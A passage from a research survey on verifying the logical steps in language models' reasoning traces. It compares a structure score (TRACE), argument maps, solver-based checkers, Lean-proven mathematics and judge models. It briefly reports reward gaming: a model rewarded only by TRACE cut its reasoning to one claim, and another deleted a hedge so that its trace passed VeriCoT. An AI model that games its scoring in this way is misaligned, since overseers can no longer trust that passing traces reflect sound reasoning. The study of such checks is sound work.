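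TRACE doesn't check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because its classifier reads one sentence at a time. For example, a trace might read "Canberra has a parliament building. So Canberra is the capital of Australia." If the classifier labels the first sentence as evidence and the second as a claim, V and C are both 1 and the trace gets a perfect score, while the highest average for any model on any benchmark was 0.77. Replacing the second sentence with "So Canberra is on the coast" wouldn't change the score, as long as the classifier still labeled it a claim.

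The classifier is also weakest on warrants, the label closest to an inference. Measured against human annotations, it scored 0.55 out of 1 for warrants and 0.82 for qualifiers, which are easier to spot from words like "probably".

The score probably tracks accuracy partly because models hesitate more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, which would produce a correlation even if the score contained no information about individual inferences. The correlation is probably also inflated, because Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. Within a subject area, traces with right answers scored only 0.04–0.07 higher than those with wrong answers.

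TRACE seems to measure mainly whether a text has the parts of an argument in a sensible order. The best evidence for this comes from training a model without rewarding correct answers. With TRACE as the only reward, the model cut its reasoning to a single claim and a little evidence. With rewards for both TRACE and length, it wrote well-structured reasoning that was irrelevant to the question. TRACE can still be a helpful signal alongside a check of the answer, but it would be a poor test of whether a stated inference is justified.

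### Do structured displays help people find errors?

Maps might still be worth drawing if they help people see mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short traces, about four steps long, in six formats. None was an argument map, but some had more structure than others. The results for three of them were:

| Format | Chosen as favorite | False alarms on correct traces | Errors located |
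|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The format with a plan was the most popular, but people using it raised more false alarms than with the plain trace and failed to locate far more errors. People using the format with subproblems found most errors but also reported many that weren't there. Participants most often named this format as the best for locating mistakes.

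These percentages rest on few answers. Each person judged each format once for errors, and only some of those traces were correct, so the false alarms for the first two formats could be as few as 2 and 5 out of 26. All the inserted errors were wrong calculations or false premises, so the study doesn't show which format is best for noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 generate an argument map for each answer and turned the same content into ordinary text with headings and bullet points. The 204 participants answered 15 puzzles. After each first attempt, they saw either the map or the text and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer for five of the puzzles.

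On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people who saw the maps followed wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often and reached the right answer despite it 18 points more often. The maps had no such benefit on easy puzzles. On visual puzzles, where the task was to complete a pattern of shapes, people who saw the maps reached the right answer despite wrong reasoning 23 points less often than with text. Wang and colleagues suggest that a diagram of claims takes attention away from the picture people need to look at.

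People again preferred the less helpful display. They were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles, where maps helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual ones. Developers who choose a display by asking users which they like could easily pick the worse one.

The verbal result is the most relevant to stated inferences. Before the experiment, two coders had examined 60 maps of arguments for wrong answers and found that half contained a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence, even though the evidence was correct. In a map, that kind of mistake appears at the arrow between the evidence and the conclusion. Still, the experiment measured only whether people reached the right answer, which they could do by solving the puzzle again without finding the bad inference.

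Size is another limit. Several participants wanted fewer nodes, and one person in an earlier design session suggested at most three or four layers with three to five nodes each. The DeepSeek-R1 traces that Kim and Yang collected averaged 124 sentences, so a map of a whole trace would need to hide most of it.

Mapping has a better record in education. Nowak and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which it improved students' comprehension and a 2026 meta-analysis that found benefits for critical thinking. These results don't carry over directly to checking a model's output. Students in mapping courses usually practice drawing maps themselves, which requires them to decide which claims support which and notice what is missing. Someone who receives a finished map from a model skips that work and has to trust that the model placed the arrows correctly.

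Models, too, may benefit from practice in reconstructing arguments. Ryu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the Arguinas reconstructions before training it on seven other tasks. It did better on all seven than a model without the extra stage, although two of the gains were too small to rule out chance. On questions from law school admission tests and similar exams, the extra stage raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.0%, but training on the arguments alone, without reconstructions, raised it nearly as much, to 78.3%. On judging legal arguments, the reconstructions raised the score from 47.2 to 58.5 out of 100, while the arguments alone raised it only to 48.6.

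## Translating steps into logic and checking them with a solver

GAAR sends a whole argument to a solver. Other programs send a reasoning trace one step at a time, some of them while the model is still writing. A solver receives only formulas, so fluent wording doesn't affect its check, and it applies exact rules, whereas an entailment classifier estimates. But a language model usually has to write the formulas first, and the solver can't check whether they match the text.

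### How a solver tests an inference

To test whether an inference is valid, a solver looks for a counterexample. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and tries to make all of them true at once. If it proves this is impossible, the premises entail the conclusion. Logicians call this proof by refutation.

Here is the earlier example about the late bus, with times in minutes after midnight:

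- lastEntry = 960
- arrival = 980
- visit → arrival ≤ lastEntry

The third formula is the unstated premise that people can visit only if they arrive by last entry. The conclusion is ¬visit ("they do not visit"), so the solver adds its negation, visit. The third formula then requires 980 ≤ 960, which is impossible, so the inference is valid.

To check the last step of the museum trace, the solver assumes the conclusion is false, meaning that the collection takes longer than 75 minutes to see. Nothing in the trace rules this out, so the solver can return a counterexample, such as a collection that takes 90 minutes. The counterexample is more useful to a tester than a classifier's "neutral" label because it points to the missing fact.

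Running the solver again with the conclusion in place of its negation shows whether the premises contradict the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues run both checks and label each step true, false or unknown. Most of these programs use first-order logic, which has symbols for things, properties and relations, plus ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). No procedure can settle every question in first-order logic, so a solver sometimes runs out of time without a result.

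### VeriCoT and Charlie's benefits

VeriCoT is a program that translates each step of a trace into a formula and looks for premises that entail it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, explain it with an invented case. Under a rule in a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The trace has four steps:

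1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
   - Formula: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)
   - Premise added: the same formula, from the question
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
   - Formula: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
   - Premise added: ∀x ∀y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense
3. Anyone aged 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies.
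   - Formula: ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)
   - Premise added: the same formula with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18", from the document
4. Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.
   - Formula: Qualifies(charlie)
   - Premise added: none

Step 2 passes because 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 passes because everyone aged 18 or under is also under 21, so the document's rule covers more people than the step needs. To check step 4, the solver assumes that Charlie does not qualify. By step 3, he must then be over 18 or not live with a parent. Steps 1 and 2 rule out both, so step 4 passes too.

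It is easy to misjudge what a formula implies, even in this small example. If step 2 had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, VeriCoT would have reported missing support, not a contradiction with the added premise as Feng and colleagues write. That premise only limits his age to 18 or less, and a 14-year-old is within both limits. A contradiction would require a premise that also sets a minimum age above 15.

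The last formula also leaves out the year. If the translator dropped the year again, "Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2030" would become the same formula, Qualifies(charlie), and would pass even though Charlie will be too old in 2030.

### Three kinds of failure

For each step, VeriCoT does the following:

1. A language model translates the step, reusing existing symbols where it can and defining new ones where it must. If this keeps failing, the program labels the step *untranslatable* and moves on.
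2. The solver checks whether the formulas accepted so far rule the step out. If they do, the label is *contradiction*.
3. The solver checks whether those formulas entail the step. If they do, it passes.
4. If they don't, the language model proposes premises from the question, the documents or common sense. The program discards any that conflict with what it has accepted, and the solver tries again. If the step still doesn't follow, the label is *ungrounded*.

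A judge model can then check whether the documents support the added premises and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable. A trace passes only if no step fails. An ungrounded step still joins the accepted formulas, so a later step can pass by relying on it.

Feng and colleagues give an example of each failure. In a puzzle about animals, a trace reached the correct conclusion that the mouse visits the rabbit, but it also contained a statement that no animal eats another except where the puzzle says so. The translator turned this into a formula meaning that only the mouse eats anything and that it eats only the tiger. VeriCoT labeled the step ungrounded. The formula actually contradicted the puzzle, in which the rabbit also eats the dog, but VeriCoT missed this because it hadn't collected that fact.

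The contradiction came from a question about using certain channels in cell membranes to deliver drugs. According to the trace, the channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and they also let through large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that all such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the conflict. Detecting this conflict is useful, but it depends on the added premise, which is not in the trace.

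The untranslatable step was a remark in a tax case that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The program could not express "might". When the program reported the failure, the model deleted the remark and the trace passed. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by removing sentences with phrases such as "possible" or "not necessarily" before they test a trace. So neither program can check a careful conclusion like "the visitor may have time to see the whole collection", although both can check the overconfident version.

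### What the pass rates measure

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of puzzles built from simple facts and rules, BioASQ of biomedical questions, and SARA of cases in US tax law. The last column of this table follows from their published figures:

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Right answers among passed traces | Right answers among failed traces |
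|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

The third column, which Feng and colleagues call "precision", is the share of passed traces with a correct answer, not the share of passed inferences that are justified. A passed trace can reach a correct answer through an unjustified inference, and a failed trace may contain nothing worse than a hedge. People would have to read the traces and label the inferences to find out how many of the passed ones are justified.

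Even for predicting whether the answer is correct, a pass is useful mainly on the puzzles. On BioASQ, traces that failed had the right answer almost as often as traces that passed, and with only about 86 passed traces, the difference could be chance. The gap on SARA could also be chance.

When the program did not add premises, pass rates were only 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Almost no trace states everything a solver needs, so most passes depend on premises that a language model wrote afterwards.

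Feng and colleagues also returned the error reports to the model and let it revise its reasoning. The pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The revised traces may contain better reasoning, or they may only be easier to translate into logic, as the tax case was after the model deleted its caveat.

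### LogicTrack checks during writing

In Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, the solver checks each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to set out every step as a list of premises, an explanation (background such as "a father is a parent") and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates these into formulas, and the step gets a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

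Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, any added common sense is acceptable, and the premises are consistent with one another. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion and 0 if they contradict it or the translation doesn't run. If the translation runs but the solver finds neither entailment nor contradiction, the step gets partial credit.

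The model continues if the step scores at least 0.8 and the average so far is at least 0.5. With λ at 0.5, for example, a valid inference from an invented premise would score 0.5 and fail. The model then backtracks, rewriting the step after receiving a short error report. If two attempts fail, the model continues with the best-scoring version, so a finished trace can still contain steps that failed the check.

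Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the share of unverified steps fell for every model, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. Results on individual datasets were more mixed. FOLIO contains problems that people wrote in fairly natural English, and LogiQA comes from a reading test of logical reasoning.

| Model and dataset | Unverified steps | Correct answers |
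|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on FOLIO | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on LogiQA | 63.1% → 68.6% | 62.5% → 65.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini on ProofWriter | 37.5% → 23.8% | 54.3% → 79.9% |

Accuracy on FOLIO drops only slightly, apparently by two questions out of 116. The third row is more worrying, because GPT-4o-mini's steps passed far more often while its answers got worse. Part of the fall in unverified steps also follows from the method itself, since LogicTrack keeps rewriting steps until they pass the same kind of check that is later used to count them.

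A test on SARA suggests that the solver isn't the main cause of the better answers. Using only the fidelity half of the score raised accuracy by about 11 points for both models tested, roughly as much as using only the solver half, although the share of unverified steps went up. Making a model recheck where its premises come from seems to help a lot, even when the logic isn't checked.

### Which premises the solver receives

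A solver can confirm that a claim follows from the problem without confirming that it follows from the reasons given in the trace. Suppose a puzzle states that Anne is kind, that Anne is red and that all kind people are big, and a trace contains the step "Anne is red, so Anne is big." The conclusion follows from the puzzle because Anne is kind, but the trace gives her being red as the reason.

MATP, Zheng and colleagues' program, would label this step true because it tests each step against all the premises of the problem. It also checks whether the true steps together entail the answer, which catches traces that leave out part of the proof. VeriCoT would pass the step too, because it could add the fact that Anne is kind from the puzzle if the trace hadn't yet mentioned it.

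LogicTrack comes closest to testing whether a step's stated reasons support its claim, because it uses only the premises and explanation that the model lists for that step. But a model can list more premises than a step needs. In one trace from a model trained on LogicTrack's output, the first step lists all 18 premises of a puzzle to support a conclusion that needs five. In such cases, the solver is again testing only whether the claim follows from the problem.

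*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker check, mainly on logic puzzles about, for example, who owns which pet. The model writes one claim at a time in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat", which needs hardly any translation. A program keeps a grid of the remaining options and rejects any claim that conflicts with it. When the model writes that Alice has the cat, the program removes the cat from everyone else's options and fills in any cell that has only one option left.

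A claim can be consistent with the grid without following from any clue. Every option is open at the start, so "Alice has the cat" would pass as a first claim even if it were a guess. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up claim can get through in this way. The programs compare as follows:

| Program | What each step must do | What the solver compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | follow | everything accepted so far, plus added premises |
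| LogicTrack | follow | the premises and explanation listed for the step |
| MATP | follow | all premises of the problem |
| SymStep | avoid a contradiction | claims accepted so far |

SymStep still improved the model's answers. On 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, solved none with ordinary chain of thought, 80% with SymStep, and 97% when the program also suggested which cell to work on next. A score of zero is surprising because some of the puzzles have only two houses. The researchers attribute some of a larger model's zero scores to software that failed to read its answers, so the comparison may overstate SymStep's benefit.

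They also tested each part separately on six puzzles, three times each. With the suggestions alone, the model solved every puzzle. With only the reports of contradictions, it solved 72% and failed on the rest because it got stuck. So most of the improvement came from telling the model where to look, and very little from catching bad claims.

### How often translation goes wrong

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o's translations of 10,830 traces. When the formulas ran, the solver's verdict on a problem's conclusion matched the known label 99.9% of the time on ProntoQA-OOD (puzzles about invented creatures), 99.2% on ProofWriter and 70.9% on FOLIO. Including cases where the formulas didn't run, MATP failed to analyze about 1% of cases on the first two datasets and 31.9% on FOLIO.

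These figures are better than a tester could expect on a new question, because MATP translates again, up to three times, if the solver's verdict disagrees with the known answer. Without a known answer, the tester wouldn't know that the translation was wrong. However, the researchers found several mislabeled problems in FOLIO, so some of the disagreements come from wrong labels.

They also compared translations of single premises from FOLIO with reference formulas, and 88.3% were logically equivalent. An argument has several sentences, and if errors were independent, five translations would all be right only about 54% of the time (0.883⁵).

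A translation error can make the solver accept a bad inference or reject a good one. In one case, the translator replaced "or" with "and" in a list of things that Alex might be, which made the premise too strong. The solver would then accept the bad inference "Alex is one of these creatures, so Alex is a sterpus". In another case, the translator used two different symbols for the phrase "referee observer", so the solver couldn't connect two sentences about the same job and would reject a good inference. The translator also rendered "either a plant or an animal" in a way that allows both. This is too weak as a premise to support "it's a plant, so it isn't an animal", and it would be too easy to prove as a conclusion.

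An unjustified step that passes the solver's check is worse for a tester than a justified one that fails, because a failure prompts someone to look. Translation errors that produce a pass are also the hardest to notice.

The method works well when the translation is good. On 600 hand-labeled traces, MATP's step labels scored 94 out of 100 on ProntoQA-OOD, 91 on ProofWriter and 84 on FOLIO, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels. GPT-4o scored between 45 and 49 when asked to label the steps directly.

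Those are short problems with all the premises supplied. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) tried a solver on long traces in *When the Chain Breaks*. Their program, ReasonDiag, uses GPT-5 to find the premises of each sentence and translate them into logic, and it checks facts by searching the web. They tested it on 13 traces with 2,030 sentences, of which only 1,171 contained anything to check. ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt and no solver found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

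ReasonDiag is meant to flag too much rather than too little, because a person reviews the results. Its flags also include factual errors, so the figures don't measure the solver's performance alone. Still, someone using it on a long trace would spend most of their time dismissing false alarms. Many of these are probably caused by small unstated assumptions that no reader would question.

### Convenient premises

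Even when the translation is perfect, a bad link can pass the check if the program adds a premise that entails the conclusion by itself. For example, suppose VeriCoT is checking "Canberra has a parliament building, so Canberra is the capital of Australia." It would prompt a language model for a supporting premise, and the model could supply "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as common knowledge. The link would then pass, because the premise is true, a judge model would accept it, and it entails the conclusion by restating it.

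VeriCoT allows a premise identical to the step it supports, as in step 1 of the Charlie example. This is harmless when the step only repeats the question, but not when the step is presented as an inference. The judge model can't fix this, because it checks whether a premise is acceptable, and this one is. The judge also misses some other problems. On SARA, it rejected about 16% of the common-sense premises VeriCoT had added and rated about 23% as unnecessary.

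Hu and colleagues limit the problem by telling the model to use its explanations only for connections between words, such as synonyms and definitions, and never to fill a logical gap. This rule would exclude the premise about Canberra, but taken strictly, it would also exclude "when it rains, the streets get wet". They also instruct the judge that looks for conflicts between the explanations and the problem being solved to be lenient.

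A better defense is to check which premises the solver used. Many solvers, including Z3, which VeriCoT and LogicTrack use, can list the premises they used to reach a contradiction. For the Canberra link, that list would contain the added premise but not the parliament building. A tester could fail any link whose stated reason is missing from the list. Like the replacement check for relevance, this would cause some false alarms when a conclusion has two sufficient reasons. It would also miss the trivial premise "If Canberra has a parliament building, Canberra is the capital", because the solver would need the stated reason to reach the conclusion from it.

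### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians have checked very long pieces of formal reasoning. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the language mathematicians most often use for such proofs. Z3 searches for a proof by itself, but in Lean the author supplies the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

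On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

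- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- The proof is valid.

For the last point, they used several independent checkers, in case one had a bug. This was a real concern because people had found bugs in Lean's kernel earlier in the year. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building one of the checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that another checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the same checker examined 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other declarations and found no errors.

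So length alone doesn't make this kind of test unworkable. The proof would have failed if any step the theorem depended on had been invalid, and a trace of a few hundred steps is far shorter than that proof.

But the proof avoided the hardest part of testing a reasoning trace, because nobody had to translate it. Alpöge released it only as Lean code (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so there was no prose argument for the code to misrepresent. People had to compare only one formula, the statement of the hypothesis, with its intended meaning. Mathematicians had already written that statement for Mathlib (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), and experts had examined it. Testing a reasoning trace involves checking each stated inference, so someone must compare every formula with the sentence it translates.

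Readers can easily neglect to compare even one formal statement with the claim it is meant to express. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, warns readers to run some tests before trusting AI-written code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's finding that for about 38 of the 290 papers with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.) One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw that the code compiled could easily and wrongly conclude that a machine had checked the conjecture.

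Long prose proofs can be translated into Lean. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem based on an exposition from 1995. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers. A Lean proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence that each inference in the original text is justified, because whoever writes the Lean version can fill a gap or take another route where the prose doesn't work.

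Translating Lean into prose is also difficult. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written for human readers. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 others and proves none of them outright.

Outside mathematics, a translator also has no library of agreed definitions like Mathlib. For the museum trace, someone would have to decide whether "see the whole collection" means walking past every display case or reading every label. The first might take 40 minutes and the second three hours, so the solver's result for the last step would depend on that choice.

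## Language models as judges of single steps

A solver can't check the last step of the museum trace until someone decides what "see the whole collection" means, but a language model can read the sentence as written and judge whether it follows. It can also handle words like "might", which VeriCoT could not translate, and background knowledge that nobody has written down. Its judgment isn't guaranteed to be right, so researchers have built large sets of labeled steps to measure how often such judgments are correct.

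### Two kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the question, the trace with numbered steps, and an instruction such as "say whether each step is correct". The tester can change the instruction, for example to ask whether step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3.

A process reward model is a model trained to score individual steps. It reads the solution up to a given step and typically outputs a number with no explanation. Developers use these scores to choose between several solutions or to reward a model during training. They have trained most process reward models on mathematics, though some developers now train them for several domains.

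The meaning of the score depends on the labels in the training data. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) describes two sources of labels. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps by hand. Another group used Monte Carlo estimation, in which a program cuts the solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of the endings reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step might get a label of 0.75.

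Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a line in a trace infers the answer from Canberra's parliament building. Nearly every continuation from that line will give the right answer, so the line gets a label close to 1, although its inference is unjustified. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. This objection is too broad, because some of these models are trained on human labels. However, human labels often record whether a step is correct, which is also different from whether its stated reasons support it.

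### Correct steps and licensed links

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 solve a school mathematics problem and name the premises of each step. The problem gives the rainfall in March as 0.81 inches and says that April had 0.35 inches less. The model correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches for April, but the only premise it cited was that April had 0.35 inches less than March. That premise doesn't include the figure for March, so it can't support the result by itself.

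If a trace miscopies the March figure as 0.91 and concludes that April had 0.56 inches, that step is false, but it follows from the figures in the trace.

A step can be correct without following from its cited premises, and it can follow from them but be incorrect. A judge that checks correctness should pass the first kind of step and fail the second, while a judge that checks whether steps follow from their premises should do the opposite. So a high score on a benchmark of correct and incorrect steps doesn't show that a judge can tell whether a step follows from its premises.

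### Judging each step against its own premises

Ling and colleagues designed a format that makes the second kind of check possible. The model first writes the facts in the question as a numbered list. It then begins each step with the numbers of the statements it uses, as in "#4 (by #1 #2)". The judge receives one step at a time, with only the statements that the step cites, and outputs yes or no. A trace passes if all its steps do. LogicTrack's lists of premises, described in the previous section, follow the same idea.

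The researchers tested the format on six sets of questions, with 50 good traces and 50 flawed ones from each. When GPT-3.5 judged whole traces, it accepted 97% of the good ones but caught only 7% of the flawed ones, an accuracy of 52%. When it judged step by step, it accepted 85% and caught 54%, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy fell to 57% when the judge saw all the earlier statements instead of only the cited ones. Much of the gain therefore came from removing irrelevant text.

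GPT-3.5 is long outdated, but some of its failures would be a problem for any judge. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, each step depended on all the earlier ones, so little could be removed, and accuracy was 51%. Majority voting can correct random errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. On simple arithmetic problems, using the majority of ten verdicts per step instead of a single verdict raised the share of good traces accepted from 86% to 92%, but the share of flawed traces caught only from 38% to 40%.

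The method also missed a case where GPT-3.5 misread the question. Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has after her parents give her more. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into cents and started from 267 pennies. The arithmetic is correct if "pennies" means cents, so a judge that checks only the arithmetic will pass it.

Discarding the traces that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because the check removed traces like the one about rainfall, which had the right answer but a wrong citation. The check correctly flagged an error in that trace, although someone who wants only answers would call it a false alarm.

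### Labeling facts and logic separately

REVEAL, the dataset by Jacovi and colleagues that supplied the Texas example, contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 traces. It has separate labels for factual support, logic and relevance to the answer, though the relevance label matters little because 98.6% of steps were relevant. Agreement, corrected for chance, was modest for both factual support (0.49) and logic (0.46).

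Separate labels make it possible to see what a judge is good at. These scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to passing good steps and failing bad ones:

| Judge | Is the fact supported? | Does the step follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (T5) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |

The classifier was the best of the three judges at checking facts against a passage and the worst at checking inferences. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that training on simple factual claims doesn't carry over to complex logic. The prompted models erred differently, by calling too many inferences correct. All three judges have been superseded, but testers still use small classifiers of this type, and their accuracy on facts is no reason to trust them to check inferences.

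Judging single steps also helped PaLM 2 decide whether a whole trace was correct. It scored 61.9 when it gave one overall verdict and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the steps.

In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) labeled 5,194 steps from 1,409 traces. They labeled a step valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and grounded if every premise comes from the problem or an earlier conclusion. They call a step with both properties "sound", although a grounded premise can be false. Three language models wrote some of the traces. The rest were correct proofs that the researchers damaged by negating a sentence, inserting an irrelevant one or deleting a premise.

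Their annotators agreed 98.6% of the time. That figure is apparently not corrected for chance, so it isn't directly comparable with REVEAL's. The task was also much clearer, because the researchers did the labeling themselves, each problem contained everything needed to solve it, and "follows" meant strict deduction. People can agree on whether a step follows when the task specifies in advance what counts as background.

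One set of traces came from Llama 3 answering FOLIO problems, and 67% of its steps were valid. Sadeddine and Suchanek compared several ways of finding the valid ones:

| Method | Approved steps that were valid | Valid steps that it approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all steps if the final answer is right | 72% | 69% |
| Small Llama 3 model as judge | 74% | 89% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 81% | 64% |
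| Translation by Llama 3, then a solver | 87% | 55% |
| VANESSA with exact matching | 97% | 26% |

A judge that approved every step would score 67% in the first column, so this judge's approval made a step only slightly more likely to be valid. The judge had 8 billion parameters, and larger models do better.

VANESSA, the researchers' own program, breaks sentences into simple statements joined by words like "and" and "if". It uses a model only to judge whether one simple statement entails another, and leaves the rest to a solver. The solver also addresses the objection from relevance, because it does not derive "if A then B" just because B is true, or derive anything at all from a contradiction. When the researchers substituted an ordinary solver, the share of approved steps that were valid fell from 81% to 69%, so the paradoxes that divide logicians made a practical difference, at least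 for this program.

### Harder problems and longer traces

Three benchmarks from 2025 cover more difficult material. Their scores use different formulas, so they can't be compared across columns:

| | PRMBench | DeltaBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 6,216 | 1,236 | 200 |
| Average length | 13.4 steps | 16 sections (4,418 tokens) | 9.3 steps |
| Source of errors | GPT-4o inserted them | models made them | models made them |
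| Best score at release | 68.8 (Gemini 2.0 Thinking) | 40.8 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 85.8 (GPT-5) |

Newer models have since replaced all the ones in the bottom row.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) took correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' hand-labeled data and had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of change. A ninth category contains correct alternative solutions, which a judge should accept. People scored 83.8 overall. Models trained on Lightman and colleagues' data have an unfair advantage on this benchmark, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves them out when it uses it.

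Of the benchmark's eight kinds of change, a missing premise or condition is the closest to an unjustified inference. Dedicated process reward models averaged 54.4 on it and 61.5 on statements that contradict known facts, while people scored 81.6 and 84.8. The score averages how well a judge identifies good steps and bad ones. Approving every step would earn roughly 45, so 54.4 is not much better than having no judge. Another kind of change adds a redundant step, which the benchmark counts as an error even if the step is true and follows from what came before.

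*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, built from early reasoning models' long traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Labeling hundreds of steps per trace would have been too slow, so the researchers grouped steps into sections that each handle one subtask. GPT-4 Turbo found about 57% of the faulty sections, but only about 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty.

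Prompted judges did worse as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. Process reward models did not get worse, because they score one section at a time, but the best reached only 29.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a reason not to use a model to check its own work. Judges were generally best at detecting calculation errors and worst at detecting poor strategy choices.

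For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues gave 80 recent competition problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. Most of the problems require more than a short final answer, so a judge can't just compare the result with a memorized one.

The main score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of correct steps that the judge accepts and the share of wrong steps that it catches:

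balanced F1 = 2 × accepted × caught / (accepted + caught)

A judge that accepts everything scores 0. GPT-4.1 scored 24.7. Its two published scores together imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught about 14% of wrong ones. By the same calculation, GPT-5 accepted about 94% of correct steps and caught about 79% of wrong ones. One large process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark, ProcessBench, but 37.3 on this one.

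Hard2Verify comes closer than most benchmarks to testing stated inferences, because "X follows from Y" earns no credit unless the solution has justified Y and applied it properly. But it also marks any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong. The false rainfall figure for April would be marked wrong for this reason, and a judge that correctly accepted the subtraction as a good inference would lose points. The solutions are also exam-style proofs that the models wrote on request, without the false starts of a raw trace.

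### Several judges together

The newest large comparison is *Reasoning Jury* (Wang et al., August 2026), in which several models judge each solution. Each model, or juror, independently lists defects, giving the step, an explanation, a severity and a quotation for each one. The jurors then debate the list, moderated by another model that sees their arguments but not the solution.

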